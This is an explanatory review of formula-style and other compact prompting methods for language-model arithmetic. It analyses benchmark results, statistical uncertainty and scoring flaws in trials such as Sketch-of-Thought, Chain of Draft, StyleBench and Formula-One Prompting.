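# Formula-style prompting and language-model arithmetic: does it help, and what does it show about how models compute?

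## What formula-style prompting is, and what "computing" and "pattern-matching" could mean

Formula-style prompting means asking a large language model to show its working as short equations, named variables and explicit unit conversions, with few sentences in between. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next in a text, and it answers a question by predicting an answer. People try formula-style prompts on arithmetic, school word problems, and questions from physics or finance. They do this partly because equations are shorter than prose, and every word a model writes takes time and money. They also hope that the model will get the right answer more often if it writes out the equation first.

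*Sketch-of-Thought* (Aytes, Baek and Hwang, 2025) introduced one such prompt, called Chunked Symbolism. A related method, equation-first prompting, asks the model for the governing equations before it solves the problem, but doesn't specify how to write the solution. *Formula-One Prompting* (Nitarach, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2026) tested this method on problems from finance, physics, cryptography and competition mathematics.

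Whether these prompts raise accuracy is a fairly ordinary empirical question. It is harder to determine what a correct answer shows about the model, because a system trained to imitate text could produce neat algebra in several ways, and only some of them count as calculation.

### How a model reads and writes

Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a group of digits. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) analyzes several open models, including Llama3-8B, which has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000. Llama3-8B reads "226 − 68 =" as four tokens. A seven-digit number takes up several tokens, which the model has to combine to get the number's value.

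Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises every list, partly by copying in information from earlier tokens. The model then uses the last token's list from the top layer to calculate a probability for every possible next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the stack again.

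A forward pass has the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. But a model can read what it has already written, so once it writes "t = 1.5", later passes can use that value. This is roughly why written steps add computing power. Next-word prediction generates the working in the same way as it generates the answer, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so there is no separate reasoning module behind the steps.

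Researchers call intermediate steps before an answer a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write these steps by placing exemplars, which are solved examples to imitate, in the prompt. An ordinary exemplar might pair a question about tennis balls with the bare answer, 11, while theirs also included the steps that lead to 11. In one illustration, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary exemplar, but after the worked one it wrote out the subtraction and the addition and reached 9. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then showed that the phrase "Let's think step by step" was often enough to produce the same behaviour without exemplars.

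### One problem in four formats

A pump moves 2.5 litres a minute. How many millilitres does it move in 90 seconds? A model could write any of the following.

| Format | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 3750 mL |
| Prose chain of thought | The pump runs for 90 seconds, which is one and a half minutes. At 2.5 litres a minute it moves 3.75 litres. A litre is 1,000 millilitres, so the answer is 3,750 millilitres. |
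| Formula style | t = 90/60 = 1.5 min; V = 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 L = 3750 mL |
| Code | `t = 90/60; v = 2.5*t; print(v*1000)` |

The prose and the formula contain the same intermediate values, 1.5 and 3.75, but the formula omits the connecting words. Direct answering omits the values too, so the model has to get from the question to the first token of the answer in a single forward pass.

When the format is code, the language model turns the problem into a program, and an ordinary Python interpreter does the arithmetic, so the model never writes a result itself. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) designed their method, *PAL*, around this split. A correct program gives the correct answer however large the numbers are. A good score in this format is therefore evidence about how well the model translates problems, but hardly any evidence about how well it calculates.

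### Set-up and execution

Solving the pump problem takes two steps, set-up and execution, and either can go wrong without the other. Set-up means turning the words into the right expression, here 2.5 × (90/60) × 1000, which includes choosing to divide by 60 and multiply by 1,000. Execution means evaluating that expression correctly.

Suppose a model overlooks the minutes and multiplies 2.5 by 90. It gets 225 litres, or 225,000 millilitres, by doing correct arithmetic on the wrong equation. Another model might write the correct equation, V = 2.5 × 1.5, but calculate the result as 3.25. A benchmark score counts both answers as errors, and with direct answering nobody can tell from the output which kind of error a model made.

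Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, built a test that distinguishes between them. One of their problems, similar to the pump problem, is to find how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. They posed it in four ways.

- The original question, which requires the number 10 and so needs both skills.
- The bare expression 12 × (50/60), for the model to evaluate.
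- The original question again, with an instruction to give the expression and leave it unevaluated.
- A version with letters, x dollars an hour for y minutes, for which the right response is x × (y/60).

In the same study, writing out a chain of thought raised accuracy by 58.7 percentage points on the bare expressions, 17.6 points on numerical set-up, 6.7 points on set-up with letters, and 62.8 points on the full problem, averaged over four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. For these models and problems, then, written steps helped mostly with doing the calculation and less with setting it up.

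That result is limited because the problems come from primary-school mathematics, where the right expression is seldom hard to find. Even so, Llama-3 8B got only 45.7% of the letter versions right, and the largest Qwen2.5 model 76.8%. Two other checks still support the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues gave a model the same questions with small and with large numbers and compared the prose it wrote. In 16 of 25 cases, the reasoning was almost identical, which suggests that the model kept the same plan but got the arithmetic wrong. Nitarach and colleagues, working with much stronger models, classified 88 wrong answers from an equation-first prompt and found a correct equation in 73.3% of them. The errors in those answers could come anywhere after the equation, including in the algebra or the answer format, and the three AI judges that sorted them agreed with one another only moderately.

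### The benchmarks

Most of the trials score models on a handful of public problem sets.

- **GSM8K**: about 8,500 varied grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each, 1,000 of them for testing, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- **SVAMP**: one-unknown problems for grade four and below, which Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, made by varying existing problems so that superficial cues mislead.
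- **MAWPS**: a repository of 3,320 arithmetic and algebra word problems that Koncel-Kedziorski, Roy and colleagues (2016), in *MAWPS*, pooled from earlier collections, many of them one-step problems.
- **AQuA**: about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written solutions, from *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017). Only 250 are for testing, so a single problem moves a score by 0.4 points.
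- **LogiQA**: 8,678 four-option questions from China's civil service examination, which Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *LogiQA*, selected for logical deduction, leaving out those heavy in mathematics.

These sets differ in how well a model can do just from having seen similar problems. Cobbe and colleagues created GSM8K partly in response to AQuA, which they criticised for having highly repetitive problems.

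### Better than what?

A claim that a prompt improves arithmetic should name the alternative it was compared with. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the model Codex solved 19.7% of GSM8K with direct answering, 65.6% with prose and 72.0% with code. Code therefore scored 52 points higher than direct answering but only 6 points higher than prose. They also made a harder version of the set by changing only one number in each question, replacing it with a random integer of up to seven digits. On that version, their results table gives 5.0% for direct answering, 23.1% for prose and 61.2% for code (their running text gives slightly different figures for the last two), so the advantage of code over prose grew from 6 points to 38.

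The choice of comparison matters just as much with newer models. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 23.1% on GSM8K without written working and 91.1% with it. If a formula-style prompt scored 90% on that model, it would beat direct answering by about 67 points but still score about a point lower than ordinary prose. The comparison with prose is usually more informative, because both formats write down the intermediate values and differ in notation.

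Exemplars also affect accuracy, so a trial that compares a formula prompt with exemplars to a prose prompt without them mixes two effects. Kojima and colleagues measured an early GPT-3 model at 10.4% on GSM8K with a plain question. Accuracy rose to 15.6% with eight examples that gave only the answers, 40.7% with the step-by-step phrase and no examples, and 48.7% with eight examples that included worked solutions. The benefit of the phrase also depends on the problem set. On two collections of easy problems that need no multi-step calculation, it gave about the same accuracy as the plain question. Wei and colleagues likewise found tiny or negative gains on the one-step part of MAWPS.

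All those early figures come from models that wrote no working unless a prompt called for it. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, companies have also sold reasoning models, which write long working before they answer without being asked. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI's explanation that o1 improves its chain of thought through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Developers can now adjust how much reasoning a model does. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, effort levels can run from none to max, depending on the model, and GPT-5.5 defaults to medium.

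Asking a reasoning model for step-by-step prose may add little. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Meincke and colleagues that the benefit is minimal, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the possibility that the request interferes with the model's own way of working. OpenAI advises developers using GPT-5.5 not to prescribe the steps unless the exact route matters. Even a "direct answer" from a reasoning model may have pages of working behind it. Results from 2022 on Codex or GPT-3 come from a different kind of system, and they can be applied to current models only where someone has repeated the test.

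### Four ways to reach 3,750

The question whether a model "computes or just matches patterns" offers two options where there are at least four.

The simplest kind of pattern-matching is recall. If the training text contained this pump problem, or contained 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 often enough, the model could have stored the answer. But the number of possible sums quickly becomes too large to store. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers to add and about 81 trillion pairs of seven-digit ones.

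A model could also match the problem to a familiar template. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues define a template as an equation with its numbers replaced by letters, so (12 × 2) + 7 and (6 × 15) + 105 share the template (a × b) + c. Many problems share a template. In AddSub, one of the collections inside MAWPS, 37.2% of all pairs of problems do. For the pump problem, a "so much per minute, for so many seconds" template would supply the right expression for any pump and any duration, but it would not evaluate that expression.

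Patel and colleagues showed that crude matching can solve many word problems. When they removed the question from each test problem, leaving only the story, the best of their three solvers still got 77.7% of MAWPS right, against 88.7% with the question included. They also built a solver with no information about word order and found that it usually relied on a single word. When a problem said that John left 3 letters at "every" house and visited 8 houses, the solver correctly multiplied. When they changed the problem to give 24 letters in all and ask for the number of houses, it multiplied again and got 72. These solvers were specialised equation-writing networks that used word representations from an older language model, RoBERTa, and learned the task from a few thousand word problems at most. The experiments therefore show a weakness in the benchmarks and a possible way of solving them,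 but they did not test a modern language model.

The third possibility is a combination of heuristics, narrow learned rules that each cover some inputs. Nikankin and colleagues describe a unit in Llama3-8B that becomes active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of answers in that range. One such subtraction is 226 − 68. If a second, imagined rule favoured answers ending in 8 when the two numbers end in 6 and 8, the remaining candidates would be 158, 168 and 178. Another rough rule about size could then pick out 158. Each rule matches a pattern, but together they produce the answer to a subtraction that may not have appeared in the model's training data, so this case fits neither side of the usual division between computing and pattern-matching.

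The last is a general procedure, such as column subtraction with borrowing or long multiplication. It repeats the same few operations and works for numbers of any length, as long as there is room for the steps.

The four accounts predict different results when an experimenter alters a problem.

| Account | Unfamiliar numbers | Longer numbers | Reworded problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Fails | Fails | Fails if the model stored the whole problem; no change if it stored only the sum |
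| Template | Set-up stays right; execution needs some other method | The same | Fails where familiar wording goes with a different equation |
| Heuristics | Mostly right within the range that the rules cover, with some near misses | Falls off outside that range | Little effect on execution |
| General procedure | No change | Slow decline as slips accumulate | No change |

A model can follow a procedure and still be less accurate on longer numbers, because they take more steps. If it makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, it finishes a ten-step calculation correctly 90% of the time and a hundred-step one only 37% of the time. Rewording a problem mainly tests whether the model sets up the calculation correctly. If the question becomes how many seconds the same pump needs to move 3,750 millilitres, a model that multiplies has applied the wrong template, however good it is at multiplication.

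A model can use more than one of the four on the same problem. On the pump problem, it might take the equation from a template, recall that 90/60 is 1.5, and use heuristics within a single forward pass to get 2.5 × 1.5. Across the written lines, it would also be carrying out a procedure that no single pass contains. The mix can also change with the size of the numbers. The same model might recall 12 × 12, add three-digit numbers by heuristics, and need written column steps to add twelve-digit numbers, so a test at one length is weak evidence of how the model handles another.

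## Benchmark trials of compact symbolic prompts

Chunked Symbolism is the calculation style in Sketch-of-Thought, a set of three shorthand styles that Aytes and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. The other two are Conceptual Chaining, which links keywords with arrows (Seoul → South Korea → Won), and Expert Lexicons, which uses the abbreviations of a profession such as medicine. In the published trial, Chunked Symbolism shortened the models' working on mathematics problems by about two thirds. On average, accuracy was slightly lower than with prose, although some models gained accuracy and others lost a lot.

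### The Chunked Symbolism prompt

The prompt sets out five steps for the model.

1. Pick out the numbers in the question and define a variable for each.
2. Write the solution as explicit equations.
3. Work through the arithmetic in small steps, with one computation on each line.
4. Label the units and keep them consistent.
5. Put the final answer in a box, or the letter of the right option if the question is multiple choice.

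It also tells the model not to restate the problem and to use as few words as possible. Three exemplars follow, about a car, a discounted price and an electric circuit. In the car exemplar, the car starts at 15 m/s and accelerates at 2.5 m/s² for 10 seconds, and the task is to find its final speed. The working defines the acceleration, time and starting speed as a, t and vi, each with its unit, then writes the final speed as `vf = 15 + (2.5 × 10)` and gives the result, 40 m/s.

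Even this exemplar doesn't strictly follow the rules, since it does a multiplication and an addition in one step and drops the units from the equation. Models' answers also depart from the rules. *Sketch-of-Thought (SoT)*, Aytes's code page for the project, shows Qwen2.5-7B working out how many apples Alice has left when she gives away 3 of her 5. It writes "A = 5", "A -= 3" and "A = 2". The second line uses programmers' shorthand for subtracting 3 from A, a notation that isn't in the instructions.

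Aytes and colleagues justify the style with the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work on human memory. Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in mind, give or take two, and get around the limit by grouping items into chunks, much as they remember a phone number by its area code and two shorter parts. By analogy, an equation packs several facts into one unit. This analogy motivated the design, but none of the experiments tests it. A test would have to vary how much each line of working contains and check whether accuracy peaks at some chunk size. There is also some reason to doubt the analogy, because a model, unlike a person doing mental arithmetic, can look back at everything it has written.

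A small separate model, the router, selects one of the three styles for each question. Aytes and colleagues trained it on 14,200 questions that GPT-4o had sorted by style, and its choices matched GPT-4o's on 96.4% of the test questions. The published averages therefore reflect the router and all three styles together. To assess Chunked Symbolism alone, a reader has to check which style the router selected for each dataset.

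### Results on mathematics

The main trial covered seven models and 15 datasets. Aytes and colleagues drew 150 questions from each dataset, ran every question three times, and compared the sketches with prose chain of thought. They didn't test answering without written working, so the trial can't show how much Chunked Symbolism improves on it.

The mathematics category consists of GSM8K, AQuA, SVAMP and DROP. The router assigned every question from the first three datasets to Chunked Symbolism. DROP is a reading test with questions that require operations such as counting or adding over a passage, and the router assigned 76 of its questions to Chunked Symbolism and the other 74 to Conceptual Chaining. The last column of the table excludes DROP and averages the changes on the other three datasets, so it better isolates the effect of the formula style.

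| Model | Prose, % | Sketch, % | Tokens, prose → sketch | Change without DROP, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.17 | 86.94 | 222 → 88 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.00 | 82.72 | 190 → 78 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.94 | 79.28 | 186 → 72 | +2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.44 | 86.17 | 240 → 69 | −0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.11 | 84.06 | 233 → 85 | −4.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 70.55 | 64.50 | 232 → 75 | −7.9 |
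| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.56 | 64.67 | 235 → 78 | −10.7 |
| Average | 80.11 | 78.33 | 220 → 78 | −3.0 |

Aytes and colleagues say in their abstract that the method improves accuracy on mathematical reasoning. It did so for three of the seven models, but average accuracy fell by 1.8 points. GPT-4o's small gain came entirely from DROP, where its accuracy rose from 73.6% to 78.7% with a mixture of two styles. Its accuracy fell slightly on the three datasets that used only Chunked Symbolism.

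Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since Qwen2.5-7B gained while the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 98.0% to 90.2% on GSM8K. Aytes and colleagues generated their symbolic exemplars with Qwen2.5-32B, which might have suited the Qwen models, but they generated the prose exemplars with it too. Because the trial scored only final answers, we can't tell whether Claude chose more wrong equations when it wrote in symbols or made more mistakes evaluating the right ones.

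The choice of exemplars favoured Sketch-of-Thought, yet Chunked Symbolism still did worse than prose on average. Each prompt contained three exemplars. In Sketch-of-Thought, the router matched them to the question, so a mathematics problem came with three worked calculations. The prose prompt used the same three exemplars for every question, one each from mathematics, common sense and medicine.

### How big a difference 600 questions can show

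The four datasets of 150 questions total 600, and a score on them is an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. The standard error, the usual measure of the estimate's uncertainty, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 84%, it is √(0.84 × 0.16/600), or about 1.5 percentage points. The estimate will lie within that distance of the true rate about two times in three. Running each question three times averages out some of the randomness in the model's replies, but it doesn't reduce the error from which questions were sampled.

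The uncertainty in both scores contributes to the uncertainty in the gap between them. If each prompt had been tested on a separate set of 600 questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.1 points. Testing both prompts on the same questions reduces this error, because only questions answered correctly under one prompt but not the other affect the gap. If those made up 10% of the questions, the standard error would be about 1.3 points. Aytes and colleagues don't report the actual percentage.

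Qwen2.5-32B's gain of 2.8 points is therefore between one and slightly more than two standard errors. It is also the largest gain among seven models, and the largest of several results tends to be inflated by luck. GPT-4o's gain of 0.7 points is well within the noise. The evidence for Claude's loss of 3.1 points on the four datasets is about as strong as the evidence for Qwen's gain. The Llama losses of 6 and 8 points are harder to attribute to chance. Even on the cautious assumption of separate questions, the standard error for those models is about 2.7 points, so the losses are more than two and nearly three standard errors, respectively.

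Aytes and colleagues call the effect on accuracy "statistically insignificant" and add "p < 0.05", without naming a test. A p-value below 0.05 usually marks a significant difference, so it's unclear what they calculated. Even if a proper test found no significant difference, the data might still be consistent with a loss that matters. If Chunked Symbolism lowered accuracy by 3 points and the standard error of the comparison was 2 points, an ordinary test would fail to detect the loss about two times in three.

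A researcher who wants to show that two prompts are equally accurate must choose a tolerable loss in advance, perhaps 2 points, and then show that all plausible differences are smaller. Qwen2.5-14B has the closest pair of scores in the table, 0.3 points apart. Even with the smaller standard error of 1.3, its plausible range runs from a loss of almost 3 points to a gain of more than 2. The trial is too small to establish equality at that tolerance for any single model.

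### What the shorter answers save

The reduction in length is much more certain than any change in accuracy. All seven models wrote less in every category of question. Average length fell by about 65% in mathematics, from 220 tokens to 78, and by about 75% across all categories. The abstract's figure of "up to 84%" matches the results on German and Korean translations of a general-knowledge examination, so it doesn't show how much shorter answers to arithmetic questions become.

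These counts cover only the tokens in the model's working. The model also has to process the prompt, which is a few hundred words long, before each question. A full count would include the tokens in both this prompt and the prose prompt.

The tokens saved by using sketches could be used for extra attempts. Aytes and colleagues generated three sketched answers to each question and took the majority answer. Three sketches used 176 tokens, fewer than the 222 in a single prose answer by Qwen2.5-32B, their default model. But the majority vote scored 81.9% over all categories, slightly below the 82.3% for a single sketch. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, use short sketches in a more elaborate scheme. They generate sketches at several levels of randomness, group similar ones, and weigh each answer partly by the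 size of its group. They use sketches for efficiency, and write that Sketch-of-Thought and similar methods "typically lag behind CoT [chain of thought] in accuracy".

### Logic questions and the wrong style for the job

Sketch-of-Thought did about as well on logic as on mathematics. Average accuracy on two sets of logic questions, LogiQA and ReClor, fell from 65.06% with prose to 63.16% with sketches, while the working shrank from 292 tokens to 75. These results provide almost no evidence about formula-style prompting, because the router sent only 15 of the 150 LogiQA questions and none of the ReClor ones to Chunked Symbolism. Nearly all the rest went to Conceptual Chaining.

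A separate experiment overrode the router and applied all three styles to the same datasets.

| Dataset | Chunked Symbolism, % | Expert Lexicons, % | Conceptual Chaining, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 93.7 | 92.6 | 92.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 73.1 | 85.7 | 81.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 40.0 | 82.9 | 84.6 |

The formula style scored highest on SVAMP, but its leads of 1.1 and 1.7 points are too small to distinguish from no difference with a sample of a few hundred questions. Keywords and arrows did practically as well as equations, perhaps because SVAMP's problems are so simple that a model may need hardly any notation to solve them. A better test of whether equations matter would be to replace them with keywords and arrows on problems with several steps, or on problems with formulas and units like those in Nitarach and colleagues' equation-first trial.

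When the model had to write equations for CommonsenseQA questions, which involve nothing to calculate, it scored less than half what it did with the other styles. Its working averaged only 8 tokens, so it was writing either almost nothing or something irrelevant to the answer. Some answers may also have been in a form the scorer couldn't read. Aytes and colleagues don't say which model they used here. Their default was Qwen2.5-32B, but it scored only 63.1% on MedQA in the main trial, far below the 85.7% in this one.

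### Five-word drafts and word limits

Telling the model to be brief is an alternative to asking for equations. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked models to think step by step but keep each step to five words at most. They didn't enforce the limit, and they wrote the exemplars by hand. Their sample solution to a problem about lollipops is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". On arithmetic, drafts this short can look much like formula-style working, without the formal rules about variables and units.

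Unlike the Sketch-of-Thought trial, this one included direct answering. The results on GSM8K were as follows, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model and prompt | Direct, % | Draft, % | Prose, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with exemplars | 53.3 (1) | 91.1 (44) | 95.4 (205) |
| GPT-4o, no exemplars | 56.9 (2) | 84.4 (76) | 94.8 (278) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with exemplars | 64.6 (1) | 91.4 (40) | 95.8 (190) |
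| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no exemplars | 61.9 (5) | 65.5 (74) | 90.4 (249) |

With exemplars, prose raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 42 points over direct answering, and drafts raised it by 38. Drafts therefore kept about 90% of the benefit with about a fifth of the words. For Claude, they kept about 86% of the benefit. This is some of the best evidence that most of what prose adds on school arithmetic doesn't depend on full sentences. The remaining loss is still real, since a gap of more than 4 points is several standard errors wide if Xu and colleagues used the whole GSM8K test set. They write in their abstract that drafts match or surpass chain of thought with as little as 7.6% of the tokens, but that figure comes from Claude's answers to questions about sports.

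Without exemplars, Claude wrote 74 tokens per answer, nearly twice as many as with them, yet it scored only 3.6 points higher than with no working at all. The content of the tokens evidently matters more than their number. Xu and colleagues suspect that models need examples to produce useful drafts because this kind of writing is rare in their training data, but they didn't test the idea by training a model on such drafts.

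They also tested four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On all four, drafts beat direct answering by a wide margin (24.2% against 5.7% for the smallest) but scored 8 to 27 points lower than prose reasoning. Together with the Llama results above, this suggests that weaker models lose more accuracy when their reasoning is kept brief, although Claude's losses with Chunked Symbolism show that strong models can lose accuracy too.

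Aytes and colleagues also tested five-word drafts and a prompt that limits the whole answer to 45 words. Scores on the four mathematics datasets averaged 69.2% with drafts, 76.6% with the 45-word limit, 78.3% with sketches and 80.1% with unrestricted prose. The largest differences were on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-32B scored 67.8% with drafts and 95.8% with Chunked Symbolism.

The 28-point gap may not be due to equations alone, because the two prompts differed in more than notation. The drafts in this trial were in clipped English instead of equations. In one illustration, the model writes "Total forty-eight markers" where Xu and colleagues' exemplar would have had a sum. The sketches were also longer, at 103 tokens against 58, and had the advantage of three mathematics exemplars. Separating the effect of equations from that of the words around them requires an ablation, such as the equation-only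 prompt that Wei and colleagues tried.

The 45-word limit is a fairer comparison because its answers were similar in length to the sketches, averaging 90 tokens in mathematics against 78. Chunked Symbolism scored 6.4 points higher on Qwen2.5-32B and 1.1 to 2.5 points higher on four other models, while the word limit scored very slightly higher on the two Llama models. Any advantage equations have over ordinary brevity is modest for most of these models.

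### StyleBench

Aytes and colleagues tested their own method, so a comparison by another group is useful. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five prompting styles on 15 open models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. The styles are prose, sketches, drafts and two longer styles in which the model explores several approaches. It reports full scores for one model, Qwen-7B.

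| Style | GSM8K, % | LogiQA, % | CommonsenseQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 92.4 | 40.0 | 76.4 |
| Chain of Draft | 92.8 | 47.8 | 81.2 |
| Sketch-of-Thought | 89.8 | 51.8 | 73.0 |
| Tree of Thought | 91.6 | 32.8 | 75.2 |
| Algorithm of Thought | 92.0 | 29.4 | 79.8 |

On GSM8K, sketches came last, 2.6 points behind prose. The scores in the table are all multiples of 0.2, which would fit 500 questions per dataset. If so, the gap is about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence on its own, though the average result in the Sketch-of-Thought trial went in the same direction. Guo and colleagues also report that prose had the best average score on GSM8K within each group of small, medium and large models.

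On LogiQA, by contrast, sketches scored 11.8 points higher than prose, a gap far too large to be chance. Guo and colleagues conclude that concise, structured notation works better for logical questions. This is hard to accept given the other trial, in which Aytes and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on LogiQA and got 53.1% with sketches, about the same as in StyleBench, but 51.8% with prose. The lead for sketches in StyleBench therefore comes from an unusually low prose score.

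One likely cause is a limit of 512 tokens on each answer. Working written in prose averaged about 300 tokens on LogiQA in the earlier trial, so some answers would probably hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. The two exploratory styles, which are longer still, scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Exemplars may also have contributed, since Guo and colleagues' sample prompts include three for sketches, 23 for drafts and none for prose.

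It's also unclear which style of sketch they used. Their diagram includes the router, but the sample prompt uses Chunked Symbolism, with its examples about a car and an electric circuit, for a question about where a lizard lives. A router working as intended would have chosen Conceptual Chaining.

The CommonsenseQA results contain a more obvious fault. Guo and colleagues write that the best average for any style among small and medium models was slightly above 6%. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a model that merely lacked the knowledge should still score about 20% by guessing. The 6% figure also contradicts the table, where Qwen-7B, one of four models in the medium group, scores 73.0% with sketches. Even if the other three got every question wrong, the group's average would be 18%.

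A failure to extract the models' answers explains the low averages better than Guo and colleagues' view that small models lack the capacity for knowledge-heavy questions. The sample prompts include an instruction to box a "final numerical answer", although the correct response is a letter, and Guo and colleagues note that small models often fail to box their answers. A model could therefore name the right option and still score zero.

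There are other signs of loose scoring. In one case study, the models had to make 24 from 2, 2, 7 and 10. The tables mark "no solution" as correct, but the same case study includes a solution, (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2.

The Sketch-of-Thought trial shows signs of the same problem. On PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe medical questions, GPT-4o scored 65.1% with prose but 12.0% with five-word drafts, well below what guessing would score. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.7% with prose and 36.2% with the 45-word limit. Drops this large make the rival prompts look worse in the overall averages. The mathematics scores show nothing so extreme, which is a good reason to rely on them instead of the averages.

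### Models trained to reason

Almost none of this evidence comes from reasoning models. StyleBench includes three, a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, but Guo and colleagues average their results with those of ordinary models of similar size. A 512-token limit could also cut a reasoning model off before it finishes thinking.

*SketchThinker-R1* (January 2026) compares brevity prompts with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, that had been given R1-style training. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the trained model scored 26.9% and used 151 tokens per answer. Chain of Draft scored 22.7% with 72 tokens, and a word-limited prompt scored 22.1% with 63. On PhyX, a set of physics problems, the trained model scored 34.8%, Chain of Draft 32.5% and the word-limited prompt 31.5%. Again, the brevity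 prompts saved tokens but lost a few points of accuracy. *SketchThinker-R1* also reports that training a model to think in sketches gave higher accuracy with fewer tokens than the prompts did.

None of those prompts is Chunked Symbolism, and 151 tokens is very short for a reasoning model. A researcher testing a current one would also have to count the tokens it generates before the visible answer. The prompt may shorten that answer to five lines of algebra without shortening the thousands of tokens of reasoning before it, which would save little overall.

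## Trials of equation-first prompts on problems with formulas and units

Equation-first prompts require only that a solution begin with its governing equations, such as the compound-interest formula or Newton's second law. In the main trial of the method, Nitarach and colleagues tested five reasoning models, a kind of model that the trials of Chunked Symbolism hardly covered. They report an average gain of 5.76 percentage points over prose, but most of it comes from 200 finance questions, and part of the gain on those questions probably comes from writing the answer in the required form.

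### The prompts and the trial

The simpler of their two prompts, Formula Prompting, gives the model these instructions.

1. Identify the givens and the target.
2. Write the key equations.
3. Solve the problem with those equations.
4. Verify the solution and put the final answer in a box.

For the pump problem, the givens are 2.5 litres a minute and 90 seconds, the target is a volume in millilitres, and the equation is V = r × t, where r is the flow rate. The numbers go in only after that.

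Formula-One Prompting keeps the equation step and lets the model choose, within the same reply, how to solve the problem: step-by-step reasoning, Python code, direct calculation or elimination. If the model writes code, software runs it.

Nitarach and colleagues gave each problem once to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and two sizes of Qwen3. They compared Formula-One with direct answering, prose and code. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models.

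| Benchmark | Problems | Direct, % | Prose, % | Code, % | Formula-One, % | Gain over prose, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-Bench (competition mathematics) | 460 | 43.0 | 42.0 | 36.2 | 42.8 | +0.8 |
| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics and physics) | 1,438 | 49.0 | 55.9 | 42.2 | 57.7 | +1.8 |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 | 56.3 | +13.3 |
| AICrypto (cryptography proofs) | 18 | 76.0 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 87.5 | +7.2 |
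| Average of the four | | 49.5 | 55.3 | 52.6 | 61.1 | +5.8 |

Unlike Chunked Symbolism, the prompt does little to shorten the working. With it, models used about 3% more tokens than with prose on FinanceMath and about 13% fewer on OlympiadBench.

### What goes into the average

Each benchmark counts equally in the average, so 18 cryptography proofs carry as much weight as 1,438 olympiad problems. Finance and cryptography together make up about 10% of the problems but contribute almost 90% of the gain over prose. When Nitarach and colleagues weight the benchmarks by size, the gain falls to 2.7 points.

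On IMO-Bench, Formula-One did slightly worse than direct answering. The paper attributes this to 90.7% of the problems being too hard for every method. That figure can't be right as it stands, because each of the four prompts scored at least 36%.

They also expected physics to benefit more than competition mathematics, since physics has standard equations and olympiad mathematics often calls for a new idea. Averaged over all five models, however, accuracy on problems with a definite answer fell from 44.9% to 44.2% in physics and rose from 78.1% to 80.2% in mathematics. Only GPT-5 matched the expectation, gaining 2.6 points in physics and 0.4 in mathematics. The evidence that the prompts especially help on problems with known formulas therefore comes almost entirely from finance.

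### Adding only the equation step

Unlike the prose prompt, the full Formula-One prompt includes the equations, the menu and an instruction to verify. To isolate the effect of the equations, Nitarach and colleagues describe a matched comparison in which both prompts ask for step-by-step solving but only one asks for equations first. The equation step added 1.58 points over 9,163 pairs of answers from OlympiadBench and the part of IMO-Bench with definite answers.

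The reported p < 0.001 for this difference probably overstates the certainty, because the pairs come from five models answering the same 1,838 or so problems and so aren't independent. The effect also varied between models. On OlympiadBench, the two Qwen models gained 4.1 and 5.4 points, while DeepSeek lost 1.25.

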